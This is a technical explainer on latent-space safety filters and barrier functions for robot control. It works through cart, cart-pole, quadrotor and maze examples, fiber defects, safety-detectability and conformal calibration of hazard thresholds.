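Suppose a cart approaches a wall and its controller can set the speed directly. Let *h* be the distance to the wall in metres and let *α* be 2 per second. The condition then permits 6 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres, but only 1 metre per second at half a metre. Even if the cart always drives at the highest permitted speed, it never reaches the wall, because its distance after *t* seconds shrinks as *h*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−2*t*</sup>, where *h*<sub>0</sub> is the starting distance.

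A safety filter based on a barrier function makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the condition. If the proposed speed is 4 metres per second at half a metre, the filter slows the cart to 1 metre per second. If noise pushes the system slightly out of the safe set, *h* becomes negative and the condition forces it to rise.

A function works as a barrier only if, in each state, some available action satisfies the condition. For a cart that needs time to brake, a function of distance alone would fail this test, so the barrier would also have to include speed.

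### From a latent barrier to the robot

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows when a barrier *φ*(*z*) on the latent state *z* protects the physical system. The designer uses the latent dynamics to prove that the rate of change of *φ* never drops below −*αφ*. The encoded true state moves slightly differently from the prediction, so the proof needs a correction.

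Let *γ* be the largest latent-model error over the states of interest, here the gap between the true and predicted velocity of the latent state. Let *L* be the most that *φ* can change per unit of latent distance. The error can then change the speed at which *φ* falls by at most *Lγ*, which gives

*φ̇* ≥ −*αφ* − *Lγ*

for the true motion. When *φ* has dropped to −*Lγ*/*α*, the right-hand side is *Lγ* − *Lγ* = 0, and *φ* can fall no further. A perfect model would keep *φ* above zero, and an imperfect one keeps it above −*Lγ*/*α*.

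This protects the robot only under the further condition that no unsafe physical state maps to a latent state where *φ* is at least −*Lγ*/*α*. Lutkus and colleagues need this condition because their proofs up to that point concern only the latent state.

Two simulated cars that must stay at least 4.5 metres apart illustrate the theorem. One drives at a constant velocity, and the controller steers the other. The full state has six numbers, of which a hand-written encoder keeps three: the two coordinates of the relative position and the heading of the controlled car. An unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 metre per second pushes the cars together, so *γ* = 1. The barrier is the distance between the cars minus a chosen limit, which gives *L* = 1, and *α* is 2. The margin is therefore 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so a limit of 5 metres in the latent barrier guarantees an actual distance of at least 4.5 metres.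 In the simulation, the controlled car reached its goal without coming within 4.5 metres of the other car.

The encoder in this example drops half of the state without harm, because safety depends only on the distance between the cars and the encoder keeps that distance. All states that the encoder maps to the same latent state are therefore equally safe.

The margin can also be much larger than the model error. In a second example, Lutkus and colleagues trained an encoder for a cart that balances a pole and used a related function to show that the system settles near its resting point. The estimated error was 0.0183 per step, but the function was steep (*L* = 25.6) and its guaranteed decay was slow. The resulting margin was 3.13, nearly half of the 6.71 that the guarantee covered. The researchers estimated these quantities on a grid of states, so the example shows how to apply the theorem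 but does not prove that this system is stable.

### An exact latent model with a false guarantee

The theorem requires a certified set without merged states, but it does not say how much safety an encoder loses when it cannot provide one. Mootz and colleagues take up this question in *Latent Safety Filters*. Their main example has two coordinates:

*ẋ*<sub>1</sub> = *u* + *cx*<sub>2</sub>

*ẋ*<sub>2</sub> = *bx*<sub>1</sub> − *ax*<sub>2</sub>

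Here *u* is the action, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The encoder keeps *x*<sub>1</sub> and drops *x*<sub>2</sub>, but true safety depends on both:

*h* = (1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>) − *ℓx*<sub>2</sub>

with a positive constant *ℓ*. To make the hidden coordinate grow without leaving a trace, set *c* = 0 and choose a negative *a*, for instance *a* = −1. Let *ℓ* be 0.5 and let the controller do nothing, so that *u* = 0.

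Now compare two runs that both start with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0. In one, *x*<sub>2</sub> starts at 0 and stays there, so *h* is always 1. In the other, *x*<sub>2</sub> starts at 0.01 and grows as 0.01*e*<sup>*t*</sup>, which gives

*h* = 1 − 0.005*e*<sup>*t*</sup>

This second run becomes unsafe after about 5.3 seconds. After 10 seconds, *h* is about −109.

The latent state is 0 throughout both the safe run and the unsafe one. The latent dynamics *ż* = *u* predict this exactly, so the latent-model error is zero. The latent barrier *φ* = 1 − *z* equals 1 and satisfies its inequality throughout both runs.

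No other function of the latent state would do better. Mootz and colleagues call *φ* a certificate if *φ*(*E*(*x*)) ≤ *h*(*x*) for every reachable state *x*, so that it never overstates safety. In this system, no certificate exists, because *φ*(0) is a single number and *h* in the second run eventually drops below any number.

A runtime monitor cannot distinguish the two runs either, even if it stores the full history, because both produce the same sequence of latent states and actions.

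This is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. For any *x*<sub>1</sub>, a large enough *x*<sub>2</sub> makes *h* negative, so every fiber contains an unsafe state and the theorem certifies no latent state. Even a careful designer could end up with such an encoder, because ordinary training can reach its minimum with every unstable mode lost, as Toso and colleagues proved.

### What it takes to rule out a certificate

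The proof relies on the discarded coordinate being hidden and unstable, and on true safety falling without limit as that coordinate grows. If any one of these properties is missing, the outcome changes.

If *c* is not zero, *x*<sub>2</sub> affects the movement of the latent state and is no longer hidden. A monitor can then recover it from

*x*<sub>2</sub> = (*ż* − *u*)/*c*

This works well only if *c* is reasonably large. With *c* = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured velocity becomes an error of 1 in *x*<sub>2</sub>. Mootz and colleagues do not determine how much history such a monitor would need, or how low the noise would have to be, as *c* approaches zero.

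If *a* is positive, the hidden coordinate is stable. As long as *x*<sub>1</sub> stays within limits, *x*<sub>2</sub> does too, and it can reduce safety only by a limited amount.

Finally, suppose the coordinate is hidden and unstable but can do only limited damage. Mootz and colleagues replace *x*<sub>2</sub> in the safety function with tanh(*x*<sub>2</sub>), which never exceeds 1:

*h* = (1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>) − *ℓ* tanh(*x*<sub>2</sub>)

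For any value of *x*<sub>2</sub>, *h* is now at least (1 − *x*<sub>1</sub>) − *ℓ*. So the function *φ*(*z*) = (1 − *z*) − *ℓ* is a certificate, even though the encoder still discards a growing coordinate. With *ℓ* = 0.5, keeping *z* at or below 0.5 guarantees safety.

A certificate can be correct but not cover the states where the robot has to work. With *ℓ* = 3, the same formula certifies only latent states at or below −2, so it is no use if the robot has to work near *z* = 0.

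### How much safety a fiber can hide

The fiber defect measures this loss. For each latent state *z*, choose a reference state *x*<sub>*z*</sub> on its fiber. The defect is the furthest that true safety can fall from there:

*D*(*z*) = sup [*h*(*x*<sub>*z*</sub>) − *h*(*x*)]

where *x* ranges over all states on the fiber that the system can reach. (The supremum is the largest value, or the limit if no state quite attains it.) States that are safer than the reference don't count, because they do no harm.

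The latent barrier must not overstate safety at the reference states, so the designer has to ensure that *φ*(*z*) ≤ *h*(*x*<sub>*z*</sub>). For any reachable state *x* with latent state *z*, it follows that

*h*(*x*) ≥ *h*(*x*<sub>*z*</sub>) − *D*(*z*) ≥ *φ*(*z*) − *D*(*z*)

The earlier argument shows that *φ* stays above −*Lγ*/*α*. If *D*<sub>max</sub> is the largest defect on any reachable fiber, true safety therefore never falls below

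−(*Lγ*/*α* + *D*<sub>max</sub>)

A better latent model lowers the first term but doesn't change the second, because the defect depends on which states the encoder groups together.

A negative lower limit bounds how far into the unsafe region the system might go, but it doesn't guarantee safety. To guarantee safety, the designer subtracts both margins from the barrier and proves that the stricter barrier still satisfies its inequality. The proof may fail if the robot's actions are too weak to keep it in the smaller safe set.

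Mootz and colleagues give an example with a stable hidden coordinate, using *a* = 0.8, *b* = 1, *ℓ* = 0.5 and *u* = 0, with *x*<sub>1</sub> fixed at 0.5. The barrier is again 1 − *z*, so its value is 0.5. The hidden coordinate starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and moves toward 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it never exceeds 0.8. With *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0 as the reference, the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The latent model is exact, so the defect is the only margin to subtract, and true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A run that starts at *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.8 has a true safety of exactly 0.1 at the start, so no better guarantee is possible.

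The formula gives the following values when the hidden coordinate is less stable.

| Stability *a* | Upper limit of *x*<sub>2</sub> | Latent barrier | Fiber defect | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 | none | 0.5 | infinite | none |

The latent barrier has the same value in every row and the latent-model error is always zero, so only the defect shows where the guarantee fails.

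Calculating the defect exactly requires knowing which states the system can reach. Mootz and colleagues also prove a general bound for hidden coordinates that contract, meaning that any two of their values converge at a rate of at least *a*. If those coordinates start within *V*<sub>0</sub> of zero and the rest of the system pushes them with strength at most *κ*, they stay within *V*<sub>0</sub> + *κ*/*a* of zero. A fiber is then at most twice that wide, and the defect is at most the fiber's width times the steepness of *h* along it.

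This proves that the defect is finite, but the bound can be loose. In the worked case, *V*<sub>0</sub> is 0.8 and *κ* is 0.5, so the fiber is at most 2 × (0.8 + 0.625) = 2.85 wide and the defect is at most 1.425. The true defect is 0.4. Using 1.425 instead would lower the guaranteed safety from 0.1 to −0.925, and the check would guarantee nothing even though the system is safe.

### Which lost directions matter

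For linear systems, the designer can check in advance whether the defect will be finite. A system is detectable if its state decays to zero on its own along every direction that never shows up in the measurements. Toso and colleagues proved that a controller can stabilize a system from its latent states only if the system is detectable.

Safety requires a weaker condition than detectability. Mootz and colleagues call a safety function safety-detectable if it does not depend on any direction that is both hidden from the encoder and growing. Suppose the encoder keeps *x*<sub>1</sub> and drops *x*<sub>2</sub>, which decays, and *x*<sub>3</sub>, which grows, and neither ever affects *x*<sub>1</sub>. The system is not detectable, because the encoder loses *x*<sub>3</sub>. The safety function 1 − *x*<sub>1</sub> − 5*x*<sub>2</sub> is still safety-detectable, even though it depends strongly on *x*<sub>2</sub>,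 because *x*<sub>2</sub> decays. The function 1 − *x*<sub>1</sub> − 0.001*x*<sub>3</sub> is not safety-detectable, because *x*<sub>3</sub> eventually grows large enough to matter even with such a small weight.

This matches functional detectability, an established concept in control theory. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) describes it as the ability to determine one chosen linear function of the state over time, such as a fault indicator, without reconstructing the rest of the state. Here the chosen function is *h*.

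Suppose the initial states and the visible part of the system stay bounded. Mootz and colleagues prove that if *h* is safety-detectable, the defect is finite and any suitable latent barrier carries over with a finite margin. They also prove that no continuous certificate exists if *h* is not safety-detectable and at least one trajectory, with room around its starting point, does not become ever safer.

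The proof of the negative half extends the argument with two runs that start slightly to either side of that trajectory, along a hidden, growing direction that affects *h*. All three runs produce the same latent states and so receive the same actions, and the differences between them grow as if there were no controller. Because the two added runs lie on opposite sides of the original, one of them is always less safe than the original, by a margin that grows without limit. A certificate would have to stay below the value of *h* on the less safe run, but a continuous function of the latent state cannot fall without limit while that state stays within bounds.

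This argument does not depend on the controller, so a better controller would not help. A designer can therefore run the test before training a controller or a barrier. The test requires one standard decomposition of the system's matrices and a check on whether *h* depends on the hidden, growing directions.

The theorem does not cover directions that neither grow nor decay by themselves. These can be harmless, but they can also drift under a steady push, as in the case *a* = 0 in the table above, where *x*<sub>2</sub> increases by 0.5 every second. For such directions, the designer has to examine the reachable fibers directly.

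An encoder that keeps every growing direction makes any linear safety function safety-detectable, so one repair is to train the encoder to keep them all. In *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) show that, for linear systems, training to predict latent states can reach its minimum loss with a growing direction missing, however long the prediction horizon. They instead decode each predicted latent state and compare it with the full physical state. If the encoder drops a growing direction, the reconstruction error soon becomes large. With a long enough horizon and enough latent dimensions, every minimizer of this loss therefore approximately keeps the information needed for a stabilizing controller.

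They tested this on a simulated flexible arm with 20 sections and a single unstable bending motion. The controller from the reconstruction model brought the arm upright from a starting position with sections bent by up to 122 degrees. With the prediction-only model, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. However, the training data contained the full physical state, which a camera does not supply. The proof does not cover fixed obstacles, and neither do the results of Toso and colleagues.

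### Two carts with one latent history

Mootz and colleagues also simulate a cart that balances a pole. The cart weighs 0.4 kilograms and runs without friction on a track that extends 2 metres to either side of the centre. Safety means staying on the track, so *h* = 1 − |*p*|/2, where *p* is the cart's position in metres from the centre. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and velocity.

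Without friction, the pole's motion depends on its angle, its angular velocity and the force on the cart, but not on where the cart is or how fast it is moving. The latent state therefore contains everything needed to predict future latent states and balance the pole, but nothing about the cart's position on the track.

In both runs, the pole starts at rest with a tilt of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The cart starts at rest in the centre in the first run, and 1.5 metres to one side, moving at half a metre per second, in the second. The controller receives the same latent states and applies the same forces in both runs. The cart leaves one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in the first run and the opposite end after 1.8 seconds in the second.

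Because the forces on the two carts are identical, the second cart's lead over the first grows from 1.5 metres by half a metre every second, whatever the controller does. The second cart reaches the end of the track at +2 after 1.8 seconds, when its lead is 2.4 metres. The first cart is then at −0.4, drifting slowly toward the other end.

A barrier on the pole's angle could hold throughout both runs, and the latent model would show no error. Mootz and colleagues note that their linear theorem does not apply because the cart's drift neither grows nor decays. The fiber shows the problem without the theorem. A cart can roll at a constant speed with its pole perfectly upright, so its position changes without limit while the latent state stays at zero.

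A cart can also drift away when its safety filter has access to the full state. In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) simulated such a case. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted off. A barrier protects only the quantities that appear in it, and this filter's barrier contained only the pole's angle.

In a simpler system, the filter itself caused the failure. The original controller brought all three coordinates to rest, but adding a filter to keep one of them positive made another grow without limit. Choi and colleagues corrected the cart's failure by adding a rule that used its position to steer it back while respecting the limit on the pole. A controller with the pole-only encoder could not use such a rule because it lacks the cart's position.

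### Sixty encoders, and an error that points the wrong way

A designer would not normally discard the cart's position on purpose, so Mootz and colleagues also trained encoders to see what information they keep. Each encoder compresses the four numbers that describe the cart and pole into two. They trained 30 encoders to predict their own latent dynamics and to imitate an expert controller. They trained another 30 on the same tasks plus a safety readout, which required the cart's position to be a linear function of the latent state. All 60 learned from the same 40 expert runs of 8 seconds each.

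Both groups imitated the expert equally well, down to the random noise in its actions. The other results differed.

| | Without safety readout | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in reading the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin for latent-model error | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
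| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The barrier in this test is first computed from the position read out of the latent state. Mootz and colleagues then lower it until it no longer overstates safety at any recorded sample. They call the bound non-vacuous if the barrier's highest possible value still exceeds the two margins combined, so that some part of the track can still be certified.

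The typical values in the table explain the outcome. Without the readout, the margins add up to 0.195 + 0.803 = 0.998. The barrier cannot exceed 1 even before the correction that lowers it, so the cart has almost no room. With the readout, the margins add up to 0.377, which leaves the cart at most about 1.25 of the track's 2 metres on either side of the centre.

Latent-model error gave no reason to choose an encoder with the readout. The error ranges of encoders with and without it overlapped, and the encoders with the readout, which had usable bounds, had the higher average error. The ranges of estimated fiber defects did not overlap. Encoders without the readout often gave almost the same latent state to a cart near the centre and a cart about 1.5 metres away. The true safety of those positions is about 1 and 0.25, so these encoders hide most of the range of safety values.

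With the readout, the number of encoders that have a usable bound depends on *α*, a constant the designer chooses. The table uses *α* = 4. At *α* = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders had a usable bound, because the margin *Lγ*/*α* was four times as large as at *α* = 4. At *α* = 8, all 30 did. Without the readout, no encoder had a usable bound at any value tested, because changing *α* does not affect the defect.

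These results show what a designer could guarantee, but little about how the systems behaved. Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track in every test. The exception was in the group without the readout, which is why the table counts 29 there. One failure in 30 against none in 30 is no evidence that the readout made the carts safer.

That exception is an example of an overstated barrier. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the barrier on the four test runs that stayed on the track. In the fifth run, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26.

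The estimates do not certify any of the encoders, even those with small defects. They come from recorded samples, so they could understate the defect if an unvisited state on the same fiber is worse, and they could also overstate it. More importantly, calculating them required the cart's true position and velocity. The encoders also received these values as input, along with training data from an expert that used the full state. A world model trained on images has none of this information. In addition, no working filter was built from any of the barriers.

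The method can therefore be used as a test in a simulator or laboratory, where the true state is available, before a robot has to work without access to that state. The method also needs a graded measure of safety. In their later study of conservatism, Mootz and colleagues point out that if the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the defect is 1 whenever any fiber contains both, so it cannot rank encoders. In that study they use the overlap instead, which they can count from labelled logs.

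### Checking a set of states instead of one

Even with a good encoder, the robot's estimate of its own state is slightly wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *From Points to Sets*, which extends the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. They encode a small box around the estimated state, containing every state consistent with the measurements, instead of the estimate alone. They then require the barrier to be positive for the worst latent state in the resulting set.

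They represent these sets as zonotopes, which are boxes that linear maps may stretch and shear. A zonotope has a centre *c* and a list of directions *g*<sub>*j*</sub>, and it contains every point that lies at most one full step along each direction, forward or backward. For a linear barrier *w*·*z* + *b*, the lowest value over the set is

*w*·*c* + *b* − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*w*·*g*<sub>*j*</sub>|

so the check costs little more than evaluating a single point. Where the encoder is not linear, the method encloses the true result in a slightly larger zonotope, which keeps the check on the safe side.

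Wu and colleagues simulated a quadrotor carrying a load on a rod 0.8 metres long through a gate 1.2 metres wide and high. The state has 16 numbers and the latent state has 8. Three linear barriers limit the vertical position, the lateral position and the swing of the load. The five scenarios used the same encoder and controller and differed only in how the barriers were evaluated.

Evaluating the single estimated state led to one safe passage out of five, subtracting a fixed margin of 0.031 led to two, and the set-based check led to all five. In 135 of 3,324 evaluations (4.1%), the single estimate passed but the worst state in the set did not. In a scenario where the load struck the gate after 1.32 seconds, the last such disagreement came at 0.52 seconds, early enough to correct the course.

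The fixed margin failed because the uncertainty affected the barriers by different amounts. On average, the uncertainty could lower the vertical barrier by 0.070 but the swing barrier by only 0.006. If the vertical barrier has a value of 0.05, subtracting the fixed margin of 0.031 leaves 0.019 and the check passes, although the worst state in the set has a value of −0.02. For the swing barrier, the same margin is about five times too large and restricts the quadrotor unnecessarily.

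There were only five scenarios, and the theorem did not cover them. The largest latent-model error near the gate was 2.46, which left all three barriers with negative margins (−2.33, −1.48 and −0.67). Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the improvement as empirical. They had also trained the encoder to preserve six hand-written safety quantities, including the clearance to the gate, much like the readout for the cart.

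The set-based check only partly solves the problem of merged states. The box describes measurement error, so better sensors shrink it, but they don't narrow the fiber, which depends on the encoder. The check can even miss an uncertain coordinate completely. Because the pole-only encoder discards the cart's position, a box that allowed the cart to be anywhere on the track would produce the same latent set, and therefore the same worst case, as a box that fixed its position exactly.

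## A maze with a block that the planner's model does not represent

The fiber defect measures how much information about safety an encoder can lose, but calculating it requires the true physical state. Engineers often have only a log of actions labeled safe or hazardous. In their study of conservatism, Mootz and colleagues use such a log to estimate how many safe actions a filter must refuse because it relies on the latent state. They then compare three kinds of filter in a maze with an obstacle that appears in the camera image but not in the planner's latent state.

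### A ball, a block and three filters

A planner steers a simulated ball along a U-shaped corridor to a goal. The corridor has seven cells, and in each episode a block fills one randomly chosen cell. The encoders receive two consecutive 64-by-64-pixel camera images and the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show where the block is.

One action is five pushes on the ball, and a refusal makes the ball brake. To label an action, the simulator carries out the pushes and then brakes the ball. The action is a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block at any point. The log contains 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of these actions are hazards.

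The planner uses the world model of Toso and colleagues, trained with endpoint inverse dynamics. All three filters check the same planner's proposals, but they use the safety labels at different points in training:

- The planner-latent filter leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on its latent state, as Kim and colleagues did for the bottle of rice.
- The joint filter uses a version of the world model that also learned to predict the safety labels.
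- The safety-encoder filter has an encoder of its own, which learned from the safety labels without having to predict future latent states. It reduces the images to 16 numbers and adds the ball's position and velocity.

Separate encoders do not have to be trained from scratch. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines general-purpose vision networks as a basis for safety filters.

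Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter to accept at most 2% of hazards. They drew one hazard from each of the 598 calibration episodes that contained any, because hazards from the same episode share a block position and so are not independent. The threshold is therefore the 11th-lowest score, since ⌊0.02 × 599⌋ = 11.

### Counting the overlap

A neural encoder gives practically every logged moment its own latent state, so a safe and a hazardous action in the log never have exactly the same latent state, even if the encoder has lost the information about the hazard. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states with a standard clustering method and sort the actions into nine bins by their net push. A cell is one group of latent states combined with one action bin. The overlap is the share of safe logged actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

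Here is an invented log with 100 safe actions and 20 hazards:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |

Cells 3, 4 and 5 contain hazards, and 35 of the 100 safe actions lie in them, so the overlap is 0.35.

Now consider a filter that gives one decision per cell and must accept no logged hazard. The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that it can refuse. To prove this, let cell *j* contain *a*<sub>*j*</sub> safe actions and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> hazards. The filter has to refuse every cell with *b*<sub>*j*</sub> ≥ 1, and it refuses all the safe actions in those cells too. The share of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least

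(Σ<sub>*b*<sub>*j*</sub> ≥ 1</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub>) / (Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub>)

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

A single hazard can change the overlap substantially. In the example, refusing cell 3 adds 20 refusals to prevent one hazard. A filter allowed to miss 1 hazard in 20 would accept cell 3 and refuse only 15% of the safe actions.

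The overlap also depends on cell size. It would be 1 if the whole log formed one cell and 0 if every action had its own cell. Mootz and colleagues mainly used 100 groups of latent states, but also tried 50 and 200. The ranges come from repeated clustering.

| Groups of latent states | Planner latent | Joint latent | Safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.54 |
| 100 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
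| 200 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.37 |

The safety encoder has by far the lowest overlap at every cell size. With 100 groups and nine action bins, the 96,000 training actions fill 900 cells, or about 107 per cell. If the cells were unrelated to safety, nearly every one would contain a hazard, because about one action in six is hazardous. An overlap of 0.96 is therefore close to the worst possible result.

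The overlap can be high even when the encoder has kept information about the hazard. The clustering groups latent states by their largest differences, so it could miss a small component that records the block perfectly. A trained classifier could still use that component, because its input is the latent state itself and it can classify states in the same cell differently. Its refusal rate can therefore be well below the overlap.

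### Moving the block and nothing else

Wang and colleagues warn that hazard information in a latent model may be difficult to audit. Mootz and colleagues check for one particular hazard with scene pairs, which are two scenes that differ only in where the block is. The procedure needs a simulator and an encoder:

1. Choose a position and velocity for the ball, and an action.
2. Simulate the action twice, with the block in a different cell each time, and label both outcomes.
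3. Keep the pair if the ball could still brake safely from the start in both scenes, and if the action is a hazard in one scene and safe in the other.
4. Render the camera images for both scenes, with identical readings for the ball's position and velocity.
5. Encode both scenes and compare the distance between their latent states with the typical distance between unrelated scenes.
6. Run the filter on both scenes. It separates the pair if it refuses the hazardous action and accepts the safe one.

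They found 1,794 suitable pairs and drew 600 at random. The planner-latent filter separated none, rejecting the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepting it in both scenes of the other 116. The joint filter separated 10% of the pairs, and the safety-encoder filter separated 86%.

The distances between scenes explain these results. In the planner's latent state, the median distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 1/80,000 of the median distance between hazardous scenes from different pairs. This ratio was about 1/90 for the joint latent state and 0.88 for the safety encoder. The planner's encoder therefore gave the two scenes slightly different latent states, but a classifier would have to amplify the difference enormously to use it. The images contained the information needed to distinguish the scenes, since the safety encoder recovered it from the same input.

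It is less clear why adding the labels to the world model's training helped so little. The safety encoder learned to represent the block from the labels, so they were informative enough. The losses for predicting latent states and actions may have dominated the joint model's training. But the safety encoder also had a different architecture and an additional training target, the braking time, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. Mootz and colleagues trained the joint model only once, with a single weight for the label loss.

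A similar test could work outside a simulator. Someone could photograph a robot in one pose with an obstacle in two different places, and work out from the geometry which action would cause a collision, without anyone having to carry it out.

### How 2% overall becomes 15% for the block

All three filters met the 2% target to within sampling error, but they accepted very different shares of the hazards that the block caused.

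| | Planner-latent filter | Joint filter | Safety-encoder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

A block hazard is a hazardous action that would have been safe without the block. The planner-latent filter accepts block hazards at more than eight times its overall rate. The overall rate alone gives no reason to prefer the safety encoder.

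The calibration rule permits this. With the threshold at the 11th-lowest score, ten of the 598 calibration hazards fall below it, so the filter accepts them. Suppose the block caused 65 of the 598 hazards and walls caused the rest. If all ten accepted hazards were block hazards, the filter would accept 10/65 = 15% of block hazards and no wall hazards, and its overall rate would still be below 2%.

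If a type of hazard makes up a share *b* of all hazards, an overall limit *δ* guarantees only that the filter accepts at most *δ*/*b* of that type. For a type that makes up 10% of hazards, a 2% limit allows the filter to accept up to 20% of them. Under the same limit, a type that makes up 2% or less has no guaranteed protection, as with the rare crates earlier. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare hazards, however severe they are. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same problem for prediction intervals, which can contain the true value too rarely in one subgroup and more often than necessary in another.

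### A separate limit for each kind of hazard

An engineer can calibrate on each type of hazard separately, which gives one threshold for walls and another for blocks. Because what a proposed action might hit is not known in advance, the filter has to apply the lower threshold. It then accepts at most 2% of each type of hazard, provided that new hazards of each type resemble the calibration examples. Each type needs at least 49 calibration examples.

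*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a more refined method that gives exact coverage for every group in a finite list, even if the groups overlap. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) divide a robot's possible inputs into regions and set a threshold for each, so that an icy road can have a wider safety margin than a dry one. They use regions because, they explain, a finite amount of calibration data cannot give a useful guarantee for every individual input.

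None of these methods can restore information that an encoder has dropped. The planner-latent filter classifies both scenes of every pair the same way, so if engineers lowered its threshold until it accepted only 2% of the hazardous scenes, it would also reject 98% of the matching safe ones. Separate calibration makes the loss visible because the filter then rejects most safe scenes instead of letting the ball hit the block. But this works only for types of hazard that someone has thought to list.

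### Why refusals are weaker evidence than scene pairs

The safety-encoder filter refuses about half as many safe actions as the other two. Results from two reference classifiers suggest that the missing block does not account for the whole difference. One classifier received only the ball's position and velocity, and the other received the full physical state, including the block's position. The table gives the share of safe actions refused at three calibration levels.

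| Classifier input | 0.2% of hazards allowed | 2% allowed | 20% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and velocity | 84.0% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| Full physical state | 60.0% | 25.9% | 5.0% |
| Planner latent | 66.8% | 30.2% | 4.1% |
| Joint latent | 64.3% | 31.8% | 4.2% |
| Safety encoder | 28.0% | 16.1% | 4.4% |

At the 2% level, the classifier with the full state refused 25.9% of safe actions, slightly fewer than with the planner's latent state but far more than with the safety encoder. Since no encoder can contain more information than the full state, the refusal rate must depend not only on how much information the input contains but also on how easily a small classifier can use it. The safety encoder already extracts features that predict contact from images and measurements, whereas the classifier with the full state has to learn the maze's geometry from coordinates.

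The three latent filters perform about equally at the 20% level, probably because block hazards are rare. The planner-latent filter's error rates imply that at most about 12% of hazards (0.018/0.153) are block hazards, so a filter could accept all of them and still meet a 20% limit. Missing information about the block then does not affect the number of refusals.

### Running the planner

Mootz and colleagues also ran the planner with each filter in the same 150 episodes. The block cuts the corridor in two, and in 109 of them the ball and the goal were on the same side of it. In the table, "goals reached" and "stopped" are shares of those 109 episodes, while contacts are shares of all 150. "Stopped" means the ball had reached neither the goal nor an obstacle after 60 actions.

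| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full physical state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter and had far fewer block contacts. The other two latent filters also kept block contacts low, but they stopped the ball in most episodes, and a ball that stops early has fewer chances to hit the block. The planner-latent filter's 3% contact rate is therefore not evidence that it recognized the block.

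The safety encoder's 6% corresponds to nine wall contacts, compared with one or two for the planner-latent filter. Counting both kinds of contact, each of these two filters had roughly one contact for every seven goals reached, while the joint filter had one or two contacts for 35 goals. These counts are too small to rank the filters by safety, and they do not show that the safety encoder made each trip safer overall. The safety encoder's clearer advantage is that it let the robot finish its task.

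Mootz and colleagues do not explain the additional wall contacts. A ball that keeps moving has more chances to hit something, and as with the rice, the limit does not cover a whole episode. The training labels may also have contributed, because all the encoders and classifiers were trained on an earlier version that did not count contacts during the five pushes. The final calibration and evaluation did count them.

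The planner test also used a different classifier for the safety encoder, the one trained together with the encoder. It refused 19.4% of safe actions and separated 79% of the scene pairs, while the classifier in the main comparison refused 16.1% and separated 86%.

### From random actions to planned ones

The calibration hazards came from random pushes, whereas a planner pushes the ball toward a goal. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) proves that such a change lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most *ε* if the distribution of the scores in use differs from that of independent calibration scores by at most *ε* in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

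In the maze, a difference of *ε* = 0.1 between the scores of random and planned hazards could raise the limit from 2% to 12%. The value of *ε* can't be derived from the bound, and estimating it would require hazards that the planner itself had proposed.

Another approach adjusts the threshold during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses a method that limits the average error rate over time, even if the data distribution changes. Because the limit again applies to an average, the error rate for the block could still be high when the overall rate is low.

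### A driving model that loses the obstacle later

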